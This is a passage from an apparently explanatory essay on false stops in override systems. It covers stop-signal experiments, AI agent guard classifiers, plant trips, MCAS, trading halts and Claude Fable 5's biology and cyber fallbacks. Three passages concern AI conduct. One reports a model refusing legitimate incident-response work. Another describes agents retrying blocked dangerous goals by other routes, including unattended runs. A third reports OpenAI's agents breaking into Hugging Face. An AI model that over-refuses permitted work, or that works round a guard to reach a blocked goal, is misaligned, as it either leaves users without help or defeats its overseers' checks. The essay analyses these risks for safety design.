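The extra 136 milliseconds may not all come from an automatic pause. The patients knew that a colour change might mean "stop", so they could have chosen to wait after every change until they recognised the colour. Weber and colleagues point to an experiment in which signals that people had to ignore slowed them less when the other rare signals called for an extra movement instead of a stop. The scalp recordings are also weak evidence that the brain treated the three signals identically at first, because they can miss small differences.

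In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025) argue that the first, broad suppression can stop a movement by itself. They measured muscle activity in healthy people who had started to move and then stopped. Seventeen people pressed keys and 20 others moved a computer mouse with the whole arm. The times in this table are measured from the stop signal.

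| Movement | Muscle activity ended | Estimated stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Key press, stopped in time | 201 ms | 217 ms |
| Reach, stopped before the cursor left its starting square | 168 ms | 264 ms |
| Reach, interrupted on the way | 212 ms | 272 ms |

Supporters of the two-stage model link the cancel stage to a brain wave that appears around the estimated stopping time. If the muscle driving the movement is already quiet by then, the process behind that wave probably comes too late to have stopped the movement.

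The broad suppression had the right timing. In the reaching experiment, magnetic pulses over the motor cortex showed that it had begun by about 150 milliseconds, even in a hand uninvolved in the task. When people stopped a reach partway, the suppression ended by about 200 milliseconds, as the opposing muscles began to brake the arm. A single suppression that the brain can lift when necessary would explain this without a separate cancel stage.

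The muscle evidence has limits too. In the key-press experiment, muscle activity ended before the estimated stopping time in only 64 percent of successful stops. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute many of the exceptions to their use of one estimated stopping time per person, when the real time varies from trial to trial. Their method also leaves out stops in which the muscle never became active.

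Soh and colleagues found some muscle activity well after the estimated stopping time, even when patients stopped both hands. They suggest that the brain has to keep suppressing a movement to prevent it from happening late. But their muscle traces appear to be averages of many trials lined up on the signal. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues show that such an average can fade slowly even when the activity in each trial ends abruptly.

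*Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* (Tatz, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for a later, more specific stage. The researchers used magnetic pulses to measure how ready a forearm muscle was to act when people had to stop either a finger press or speech. Stopping a finger press required extra suppression of that muscle to offset the build-up towards pressing, particularly at the later measurements. The model predicts this pattern because it proposes a broad pause followed by a specific cancellation.

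Both sides therefore accept that a fast, broad suppression occurs, but disagree about whether stopping needs anything more. Some supporters of the two-stage model now call it "pause-then-retune". In that version, the slower process can also adjust a movement or replace it with another. Weber and colleagues note that, if so, the pause alone might be enough to stop a movement.

They also suggest experiments to help settle the question. Researchers could show people the same rare, harmless signal in a task that involves stopping and in one that doesn't. If the pause is automatic, it should be about equally strong in both. Researchers could also study people who decide on their own to cancel a movement, with no outside signal to surprise them. If those people stop just as well without any sign of a pause, stopping doesn't depend on one. A more direct test would disrupt the supposed cancel stage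 just after the muscle has gone quiet. If the movement then came back, that stage must have been suppressing it.

### Retries after a block

Because auto mode lets an agent look for another route after a block, a false stop usually costs one retry. If the first block ended the session, a 0.4 percent false-stop rate would wrongly end about a third of sessions within 100 checked actions:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

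But an agent that can retry gets more chances to do something dangerous. Suppose it keeps trying to reach the same dangerous goal in different ways, and the guard independently misses 17 percent of the attempts. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43 percent.

The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one command is likely to block a similar one, and an agent often changes course after a block. Even so, the calculation shows why auto mode hands the decision to the user after three blocks in a row. The limit of 20 blocks in total covers an agent that returns to the same goal between other tasks.

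Three blocks in a row also suggest that something is wrong. If false stops were independent, the chance that three particular harmless actions in a row would all be blocked would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. In practice, false stops come in clusters, because a classifier that lacks some fact, such as that a storage server belongs to the company, will keep making the same mistake. According to Anthropic's current documentation, this kind of missing context usually causes repeated blocks. In that case, the user can approve the action, and auto mode resumes.

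According to the documentation, auto mode no longer ends a session at either limit when there is no user to ask. It refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working. This prevents a cluster of false stops from ending a long overnight job, but it also lets the agent keep retrying with nobody watching. If the company in the running example leaves agents unattended, it should count the blocks in its own software and end any session that reaches a limit.

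### When the two checks disagree

Actions that the quick check flags and the careful check then releases deserve special treatment. In the running example, there are about 810 of these a day, of which one is dangerous on average. The quick check passes about 9,140 others, of which only 0.66 are dangerous on average. An action that was flagged and then released is therefore about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as one that the quick check passed.

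The company could have its software save a snapshot before it runs each of those 810 actions. This would slow down only 8 percent of the agent's work but cover about 60 percent of the dangerous actions that get through. A snapshot helps only if someone notices the damage and the restore script can undo it.

For actions that a snapshot can't undo, the company could limit what the careful check may let through. Since the classifier's usual mistake is about permission, one remedy is to disregard permission for a few kinds of action. Anthropic has done this for sending code or secrets outside. The classifier should never approve such an action, even at the user's request, so a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. For other dangerous actions, the user's approval has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch that a command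 would overwrite. These stricter rules will also block some actions that the user wanted.

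## Setting the threshold and paying for false stops

A rule that blocks some wanted actions can still be worth having, depending on how harmful a false stop would be, how harmful a missed stop would be, and how likely the action is to be dangerous.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, F the cost of a false stop, and M the damage that a missed stop lets through. Stopping the action costs F if it was harmless, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × F. Allowing it costs M if it was dangerous, so the expected cost of allowing it is p × M. Stopping is cheaper when

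p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a false stop costs the company in the running example $2 in delay and retries, and a missed stop costs $1,998 in repairs. The threshold is 2/2,000, or 0.1 percent, so the company should stop any action with more than one chance in a thousand of being dangerous. The share of its agent's actions that are dangerous is also 0.1 percent, so without a guard the company would lose $19,980 a day whether it allowed or blocked everything.

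A low threshold is justified when a false stop does little harm. The brain's pause after a harmless signal lasts a fraction of a second, so pausing at almost anything striking can be worthwhile. A plant shutdown can halt production for a day, so it needs stronger evidence.

The rule requires the actual probability that an action is dangerous, and a guard's score usually isn't that probability. If only 17 percent of the actions that score 0.9 turn out to be dangerous, the company should compare 17 percent with the threshold, rather than 0.9. Somebody has to review a sample of actions at each score to find that figure.

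### When danger is rare

Even a guard with known error rates doesn't determine p by itself, because p also depends on how common danger is. Let b be the share of all actions that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous actions that the guard stops, and a the share of harmless actions that it stops. The probability that a stopped action is dangerous is

p = s × b / (s × b + a × (1 − b)).

Auto mode's error rates give s = 0.83 and a = 0.004. The table shows how the same guard performs as danger becomes rarer.

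| Dangerous actions among 10,000 | False stops | True stops | Share of stops that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 32% |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 83% |
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 98% |

If the company switched to a safer agent, its guard would seem to get worse, because users would see the same 40 false stops a day but hardly any true ones.

A threshold can be right even when a high share of its stops are false. If the company blocked everything that the quick check flags, false stops would rise from 40 to about 850 a day, but missed stops would fall from 1.7 to 0.7. To choose between the two settings, the company should look at the actions that one would block and the other would allow.

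| Result of the checks | Harmless actions | Dangerous actions | Probability of danger | Block if a missed stop costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 40 | 8.3 | 17% | 5 false stops |
| Quick check flags it, careful check releases it | 809 | 1.0 | 0.13% | 780 false stops |
| Quick check passes it | 9,141 | 0.7 | 0.007% | 13,900 false stops |

The last column is the number of harmless actions for each dangerous one, which is another way to write the threshold rule. If a false stop costs $2 and a missed stop costs $1,998, a missed stop costs about as much as 1,000 false ones. The company should block everything the quick check flags, even though nearly all of those stops would be false. If a missed stop cost only $200, the company should let the careful check release actions. If a missed stop cost more than about $28,000, the company should block every action, which amounts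 to not using the agent.

These figures depend on the company knowing how many dangerous actions its agent takes. If the true number were one a day instead of ten, every figure in the last column would be about ten times as high. The number is hard to check because most misses leave no record. A reviewer would have to read about 14,000 actions that the quick check had passed to find a dangerous one.

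### When a "safe failure" isn't safe

Plant engineers call a false stop a spurious trip. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes a fault that causes one as a "safe failure" because the fault puts the process into its safe state. This makes sense when engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand, since a valve that closes too readily will still close when needed. But Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that OREDA, a collection of oil and gas reliability data, classes the same event as critical because it stops production.

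A false stop can also be dangerous, even when it is called "safe". Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates during normal driving, and a valve that closes by mistake at the outlet of a production separator, a vessel in which oil, gas and water settle apart. If the wells keep flowing, the fluid has nowhere to go. Even an uneventful shutdown stresses the equipment, and the restart can be dangerous, as it was at Texas City. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, adds that operators who stop trusting a trip may bypass it.

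Some false trips happen when the equipment is working. A flame detector may trip on reflected sunlight, or it may correctly detect a welder's torch. A better detector would prevent only the first kind of false trip, because the torch's flame is real. The second kind also happens with guard models, which may correctly detect a deletion, but whether it is harmful depends on what the user wanted.

IEC 61511 requires the plant's specification to state a maximum allowable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. According to Ye, engineers often ignore this requirement, partly because neither standard contains a formula for calculating the rate.

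One way to set the limit is to work back from the risk of restarting. In the pressure vessel from the first section, the trip reduces the expected frequency of an explosion from one in 1,000 years to the target of one in 100,000. Suppose each restart carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally serious accident, and the trip activates falsely once a year. The total frequency of serious accidents is then

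0.00001 + 1 × 0.0001 = 0.00011 per year,

or about one in 9,000 years. The trip is still worth having, because it prevents about ten times as much risk as its false trips add. But the vessel now misses its target by a factor of 11. To keep the risk from restarts no higher than the target itself, the plant could allow at most one false trip every ten years.

The plant can then compare this limit with what its equipment is likely to do. In a simple chain with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, any of the three can cause a false trip, so their rates add up. If the sensor does so once in 50 years, the logic once in 200 and the valve once in 25, the total is

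0.02 + 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.065 per year,

or one false trip in about 15 years. That meets the limit, but a site with 40 such functions would still have two or three false trips a year. Plants often reduce the rate by having several sensors vote.

A plant therefore has one limit for missed stops and another for false stops, and doesn't have to put a price on a death. If no trip setting meets both limits, the plant needs better equipment, because changing the setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

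### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down while a pilot was flying by hand. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to Code7700, an aviation website, MCAS was meant for circumstances so narrow that an ordinary airline pilot would never see it activate unless a sensor failed. Almost any activation on a passenger flight would therefore be false, even if sensors seldom failed.

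On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the sea off Java, killing all 189 people on board. AIN (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine main contributing factors and also blamed poor regulatory oversight, maintenance lapses and the crew's teamwork.

FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review, explains how one bad sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. Because the sensor was still reading too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, their normal control for this.

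After the crash, the regulator ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, which relied on pilots to recognise a false intervention and respond in time while several other warnings were going off. On March 10, 2019, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded, and the investigation again traced them to an incorrect reading from a single sensor.

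Boeing made three main changes to MCAS. The software now uses both of the aircraft's sensors, so one bad reading can't activate it. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It must also stop moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the elevator. The first two changes make false interventions rarer, and the third makes each one less dangerous. A single failed sensor may now prevent MCAS from acting when it should, but MCAS is needed so rarely that this risk is much more acceptable than the risk of a false intervention.

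The regulator also decided that safe flight after a stabiliser fault must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. A designer who assumes that somebody will correct a false stop should likewise check whether safety depends on how quickly that person acts.

### The trading pauses of August 24, 2015

In a falling market, it can be hard to tell which stops are false, because nobody knows the right price. The best evidence comes from the 1,278 single-stock pauses of August 24, 2015. According to the SEC's breakdown in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares, and 220 were in other securities. The affected products paused more than three times each on average, while 80 percent of all exchange-traded products didn't pause at all.

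An exchange-traded fund's price should stay close to the value of the shares it holds. On the morning of August 24, 2015, many funds fell much further than their holdings. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary, which describes a surge of selling when unusually few orders were waiting. In the opening minutes, trading volume in these products was more than five times its normal level, and the orders waiting near the best price had shrunk by more than 90 percent. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* also attributes the trading pauses to this combination.

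Late openings made the funds harder to value. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 that morning it had opened only 38 percent of its companies in the S&P 500. But late openings can't fully explain the funds' low prices, because a large fund that holds only Nasdaq stocks also fell well below the value of its holdings, although Nasdaq had opened all its stocks on time.

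Many of the pauses seem to have delayed the recovery. Nadig (2015) reports in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60 percent of them came while prices were rising from their lows. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, set narrow limits on how far a price could move in a reopening auction. SEC staff found that these limits slowed the rebound and may have caused further pauses, according to Financial Advisor.

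Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $48 a share, but trading in the fund has paused at $36. If an auction can raise the price by at most 10 percent, the fund can reopen no higher than $39.60. Buyers who know its real value then push the price to the top of its band, and trading pauses again. As with MCAS, the stop repeats because the reset doesn't remove its cause.

The market-wide breaker may have failed to trip that morning when it should have. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8 percent, and the live value of its holdings fell 8 percent, but the official index fell only 5.2 percent, short of the 7 percent limit. The index lagged, as it would again in March 2020, because many New York stocks had not yet opened. But it isn't clear that a halt would have helped. The fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt might have interrupted the rebound.

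The exchanges responded mainly by changing how trading restarts. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading in a stock after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not reopened it. Under an amendment described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), those exchanges must wait for the main exchange's reopening price, unless a technical fault prevents it from reopening. Trading cannot resume anywhere without a price band. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeat pauses. The amendment did not change the bands' ordinary width.

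### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false stops when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Classifiers checked each request. If one flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

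The fallback makes a false stop less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If a false stop costs the user $10 with a refusal and $1 with the fallback, and a missed stop costs $10,000, the best threshold for stopping a request drops from about a 0.1 percent chance of harm to about 0.01 percent. Anthropic can then stop requests that are ten times less likely to be harmful.

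At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with auto mode's 0.4 percent of harmless actions, because it counts justified stops as well as false ones and a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, a 5 percent session rate would mean about 0.26 percent of requests. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the stops were distributed. Most users never saw one, while a biologist would have seen them constantly, because the classifier blocked almost all biology questions.

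Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the reasoning. The company's tests showed that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmful requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary research. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. A precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and Anthropic preferred to release the model to everyone else in the meantime. The broad block left biologists little worse off than a delayed launch, when they would have been using an older model anyway.

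Anthropic sets its classifier's threshold well inside the range of harmless requests, so that the classifier is still likely to block a harmful request that has been disguised. Anthropic calls the blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

Under the threshold rule, a request can be very likely harmless and still worth blocking. If the harm from a missed stop, M, is a million times the harm from a false one, F, the threshold is about one in a million. A question with one chance in 100,000 of helping an attacker is then ten times over the threshold. But the threshold depends on M, and nobody can measure M for a catastrophe that has never happened. If M were a thousand times F, the same question would be far below the threshold.

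On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

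Raising the threshold reduces false stops but lets more harmful requests through, while a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce false stops without making the system less safe. Anthropic attributes its reduction to a better classifier and says it checked that the new one still generally triggers on dangerous material. But it published no miss rates from before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85 percent reduction came from the better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

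Some false stops in Fable 5 repeat for the same reason as the trading pauses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's messages, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays with the weaker model. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the original material is still in the conversation.

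### Blocked in the middle of an incident

Security teams complain about false stops because they often can't wait. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how a piece of malware operates, and an analyst has to do it by hand. Attackers can avoid this delay by choosing models that don't refuse.

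Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud-hosted model refused to do the forensic work. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused or say how long the delay was. He cites Fable 5 separately, as an example of a new model with tighter restrictions, so the Hugging Face case isn't evidence about Fable 5's classifiers.

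But such blocks are mistakes by Anthropic's definitions. The company lists incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart to study it as benign uses that its classifiers are not meant to stop, though it concedes that some of these uses fall within the safety margin. Its billing rules suggest that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in biology. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests that it blocked before any output, but only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which included biology but not cybersecurity.

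Bianco's complaint affects both F and M in the threshold rule. During an attack, F is much higher than usual because an hour's delay may let the intruder reach more machines. He also argues that freely available models have nearly caught up. If so, M is lower than it seems, because blocking a request does little good when the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic accepts the principle behind the second argument. When it grades ways around its safeguards, it measures what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. By that standard, getting a model to find a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would give an attacker nothing now that every scanner detects it. The disagreement is therefore about how far Fable 5 is ahead of other models. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available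 models can't find. Bianco's argument about M is weakest for those searches and much stronger for routine work that any good model can do.

The best remedy for defenders is probably to identify them, because p for the same request can differ greatly depending on who sends it. Suppose one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind comes from an attacker. If checking users' identities and employers reduces that to one in 100,000 among approved users, the provider can allow the request for them and keep blocking it for everyone else. Anthropic runs programmes of this kind for security and biology. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and to have another model ready before an incident.

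### Different thresholds for different actions

The company in the running example shouldn't use one threshold for everything, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose a false stop costs $2 whatever the agent was doing. The damage figures below are also assumptions.

| What a missed stop would do | Damage | Threshold | What to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files that have a recent snapshot | $200 | 1% | Actions that both checks flag |
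| Overwrite a week's work with no copy | $5,000 | 0.04% | Everything that the quick check flags |
| Send the customer database outside | $500,000 | 0.0004% | Every action of this kind, until a person approves it |

The last column compares each threshold with the probabilities of danger calculated earlier, which are averages over all the agent's actions. Once the company has enough data, it should replace these averages with a separate figure for each kind of action, because some kinds, such as uploads to outside addresses, may be dangerous much more often than one time in a thousand.

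Asking a person about every upload is affordable if uploads are rare. Twenty reviews a day at $2 each would cost $40 a day. But people often approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, so the company should still run the guard on uploads and show the person what it flagged.

The company can also save money by letting the agent continue with other work while it waits for an answer, which might cut the cost of a false stop from $2 to 50 cents. The threshold for overwriting a week's work would then drop from 0.04 to 0.01 percent, and the same budget would cover four times as many false stops.

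## When the controlled system anticipates the stop

The threshold calculations so far assume that the agent takes ten dangerous actions a day wherever the company sets the threshold. That is true only if the override has no effect on the agent until it is triggered. But expecting an override can change behaviour even when nothing is stopped. A trader who expects a halt may sell before it starts, and a person who expects a stop signal may press the button later.

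The remedy depends on the cause. Traders know the rule and can see the limit getting closer, so they act before it is reached. A robot may learn from past interruptions that some actions bring little reward. Developers can also create the problem by training a model not to show a sign that the override relies on.

### The magnet effect

Economists call it a magnet effect when a trading limit draws prices towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen even if nobody panics.

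The model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company will grow. Without a breaker, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and value a share at $100, while the pessimists own 10 percent and value it at $98. The price is then about $99.80. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford.

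In the model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day. An optimist in debt couldn't sell if bad news arrived during the halt, and might lose everything. So the optimists sell enough shares to repay all their debts before the market closes. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will put all their money into them only if the price falls to $98. The halt therefore lowers the price by 1.8 percent without any news about the company.

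If the two groups were equally rich, the price would start at about $99 and fall by only 1 percent. The effect is therefore stronger when pessimists own less of the market. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) call this result surprising in an earlier draft with the same title.

Because the optimists anticipate the halt, they start repaying their debts before the price reaches the limit. Each piece of bad news then moves the price further than it otherwise would. In an early worked example with a 5 percent limit, daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price movement) was about 3 percent without a breaker. With a breaker, volatility at the limit was 6 percent if the price got there a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5 percent if it got there three-quarters of the way through, when investors faced a shorter wait.

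Higher volatility makes a halt more likely. If a price moves at random with daily volatility σ, the chance that it falls by a further x percent within a fraction h of the trading day is roughly

P = 2Φ(−x / (σ√h)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an index that is 1 percent above its limit, and a period of half an hour in a day of six and a half hours. With volatility of 3 percent, the chance of a halt is 23 percent. With volatility of 4.5 percent, it is 42 percent. An exchange that chooses its limit from price records made before it had a breaker will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trip, as the 2017 draft warns.

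The model leaves out most of the reasons for halting trading, such as panic among investors and an exchange falling behind with orders. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) is about one of the missing dangers, a run in which investors sell because they fear that others will, much as depositors rush to withdraw money from a failing bank. The magnet effect can also reverse if the optimists are rich enough to hold the whole market without borrowing.

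Chen and his co-authors tested the model on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached its limit, volatility rose faster and faster, sharp falls became more likely, and trading increased. The model predicts all of this. But a market near its limit is already falling hard, and falling markets tend to be volatile even without a breaker. A better test would compare similar falls with and without one.

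### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China provides something close to that test. Its CSI 300 share index lost 45 percent between June and August 2015, and regulators responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on January 1, 2016. The breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it moved 7 percent.

On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5 percent limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached the 7 percent limit at 1:33. On January 7, it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker from January 8, after four trading days.

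The two Chinese limits were only 2 points apart, compared with 6 points for the first two American limits. By the formula above, a market with 3 percent daily volatility has an 18 percent chance of falling another 2 points within a quarter of a trading day, but practically no chance of falling another 6. Real markets have more extreme days than the formula allows for, but the difference is still large. Anyone who held shares when Chinese trading resumed had good reason to fear that the market would soon close for the rest of the day.

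Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for signs of that fear in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a limit, ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price change would be a fall stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely. Traders also became more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders didn't grow to meet them. In a comparison period without a breaker, the index moved far enough to have triggered one, but the researchers found no significant link between jumps and the distance to where the limit would have been.

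This is the best evidence for a magnet effect in a market-wide breaker, but it comes from two days of falling prices. News could have started the falls, and the breaker could have made them worse. China's central bank set the yuan lower on January 7, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Jian and colleagues argue that no major economic news explains the falls, but these events make that debatable.

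### The American halts of March 2020

Evidence from the four American halts of March 2020 seems to point the other way. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts instead of rushing to sell. After trading resumed, prices steadied on average and selling pressure eased. The federation is the exchanges' industry group, so it has an interest in the findings.

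Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, studied the same halts with a difference-in-differences method. This method compares changes in an affected group and a comparison group over the same period, to remove the effects of whatever was happening to both. They found that halts made prices more volatile at first and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. But halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market overall.

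The reported results concern what happened after trading resumed, so they don't show whether there was a magnet effect. The prospect of a halt can prompt people to sell beforehand, even if the halt itself helps buyers return afterwards.

The timing of the halts also limits what anyone can learn from them. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, shows that trading had lasted 4 minutes 13 seconds before the halt on March 9, 5 minutes 44 seconds on March 12 and one second on March 16. Those three halts followed less than ten minutes of ordinary trading in total. The fourth, on March 18, was the only one that came after a slide during the day, which lasted about two hours.

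On the first three days, S&P 500 futures had already fallen to their own 5 percent limit overnight. Anyone who feared a halt could have tried to sell futures hours before the stock market opened, and a study of stock trades would miss this. The federation's study also used companies near the cutoff for S&P 500 membership, according to its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. A trader wanting to leave the whole market quickly would be more likely to sell index futures, which Chen and his co-authors studied, than shares in these companies.

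The two sides may also be measuring different things. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, thought that prices fell faster as they neared the limit in March 2020. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found the same acceleration across nine halts in six countries that month, but trading volume fell in most cases. If buyers withdraw faster than sellers, a few sales can push the price down a long way, so the price can speed towards the limit even while traders hold back.

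The largest sample comes from Europe, where exchanges briefly interrupt trading when a price moves too far. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 of these interruptions and found no magnet effect. Trading slowed and volatility fell as prices approached the limit. Traders can hardly rush to trade ahead of a limit they don't know, and the pattern was the same whether or not the exchange had published its limits.

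| Study | Halts | How long traders were locked in | Just before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Two days in China, January 2016 | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | More price jumps, with steady ordinary volatility |
| *Circuit breakers and market quality* | Four in the United States, March 2020 | 15 minutes | Less aggressive trading |
| Dong and colleagues | Nine in six countries, March 2020 | Varied by country | Faster price movement, mostly on lower volume |
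| Clapham | 3,271 in Europe | A short interruption | Slower trading and lower volatility |

These results fit a magnet effect that grows with the length of the expected lock-in. The model implies this too, since its volatility reaches a lower peak late in the day. But the markets in the table differ in many other ways. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) attributes the mixed findings partly to differences between exchanges' rules. It adds that market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have had to study single stocks or futures, and that many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what happened in the minutes before a halt.

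An exchange can reduce the incentive to sell early without giving up halts. Chen advises setting the limit in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which would have given China a wider limit than the United States instead of a narrower one. He also wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, because a large fall alone doesn't show that a market has stopped working. In a model by Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, 2019), a halt triggered by volatility had weaker side effects than one triggered by price.

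Better information during a halt may also help. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) found that breakers in a laboratory market could have perverse effects on trading when investors had poor information. Since October 2020, American index futures have resumed trading after 10 minutes of a 15-minute halt, so stock traders can see futures prices before their own market reopens.

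### Slowing down in case of a stop signal

People in a stop-signal task don't rush to beat the signal. If they expect one, they respond more slowly, which psychologists call proactive slowing.

Castro-Meneses, Johnson and Sowman (2015), in *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition*, measured proactive inhibition in 44 people. Participants responded to coloured circles by pressing a button or making a short vowel sound. A blue circle meant that they should respond and that no stop signal would follow. A yellow circle also meant that they should respond, but if it turned purple, they had to stop. Before each block of trials, participants learned whether one-third or two-thirds of the yellow circles would turn purple.

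People took 51 milliseconds longer to respond to yellow circles than to blue ones when the chance of a stop was one-third, and 142 milliseconds longer when it was two-thirds.

The race model shows how much this helps. In the earlier example, go times averaged 500 milliseconds and the stop process finished 420 milliseconds after the cue, so 21 percent of presses escaped. If the person slowed by 51 milliseconds, about 10 percent would escape, and if they slowed by 142 milliseconds, about 1 percent would.

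People slowed down even when there was nothing to stop. In the blocks with more stop signals, they also responded 20 milliseconds later to blue circles, which were always safe.

People also stopped faster when stops were more likely, with an average stop-signal reaction time of 202 milliseconds, compared with 240 when stops were less likely. Castro-Meneses and colleagues suggest that preparing for a stop partly activates the brain's stopping network in advance. In the blocks with more stops, people who slowed more also tended to stop faster, but the correlations were weak (−0.35 for speech and −0.27 for button presses), and the other blocks showed no significant correlation. Several earlier studies, most of them smaller, found that the likelihood of a stop made no difference to stopping speed.

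Slowing can also defeat the purpose of the task. The researchers excluded one participant who slowed so much over the session that they stopped successfully on 96 percent of stop trials, when the adjustable delay should have kept the figure near 50 percent. This person succeeded by waiting, so their results were a poor measure of how fast they could stop.

Traders and participants both foresee a stop, but only traders gain by acting before it, because selling early avoids the lock-in. Participants have nothing to gain by pressing before a stop signal, since their instructions count a cancelled press as a success. A designer can therefore ask what the controlled system would gain by acting before the stop. If it would gain a lot, a warning that the stop is near may make things worse.

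### Robots that learn from interruptions

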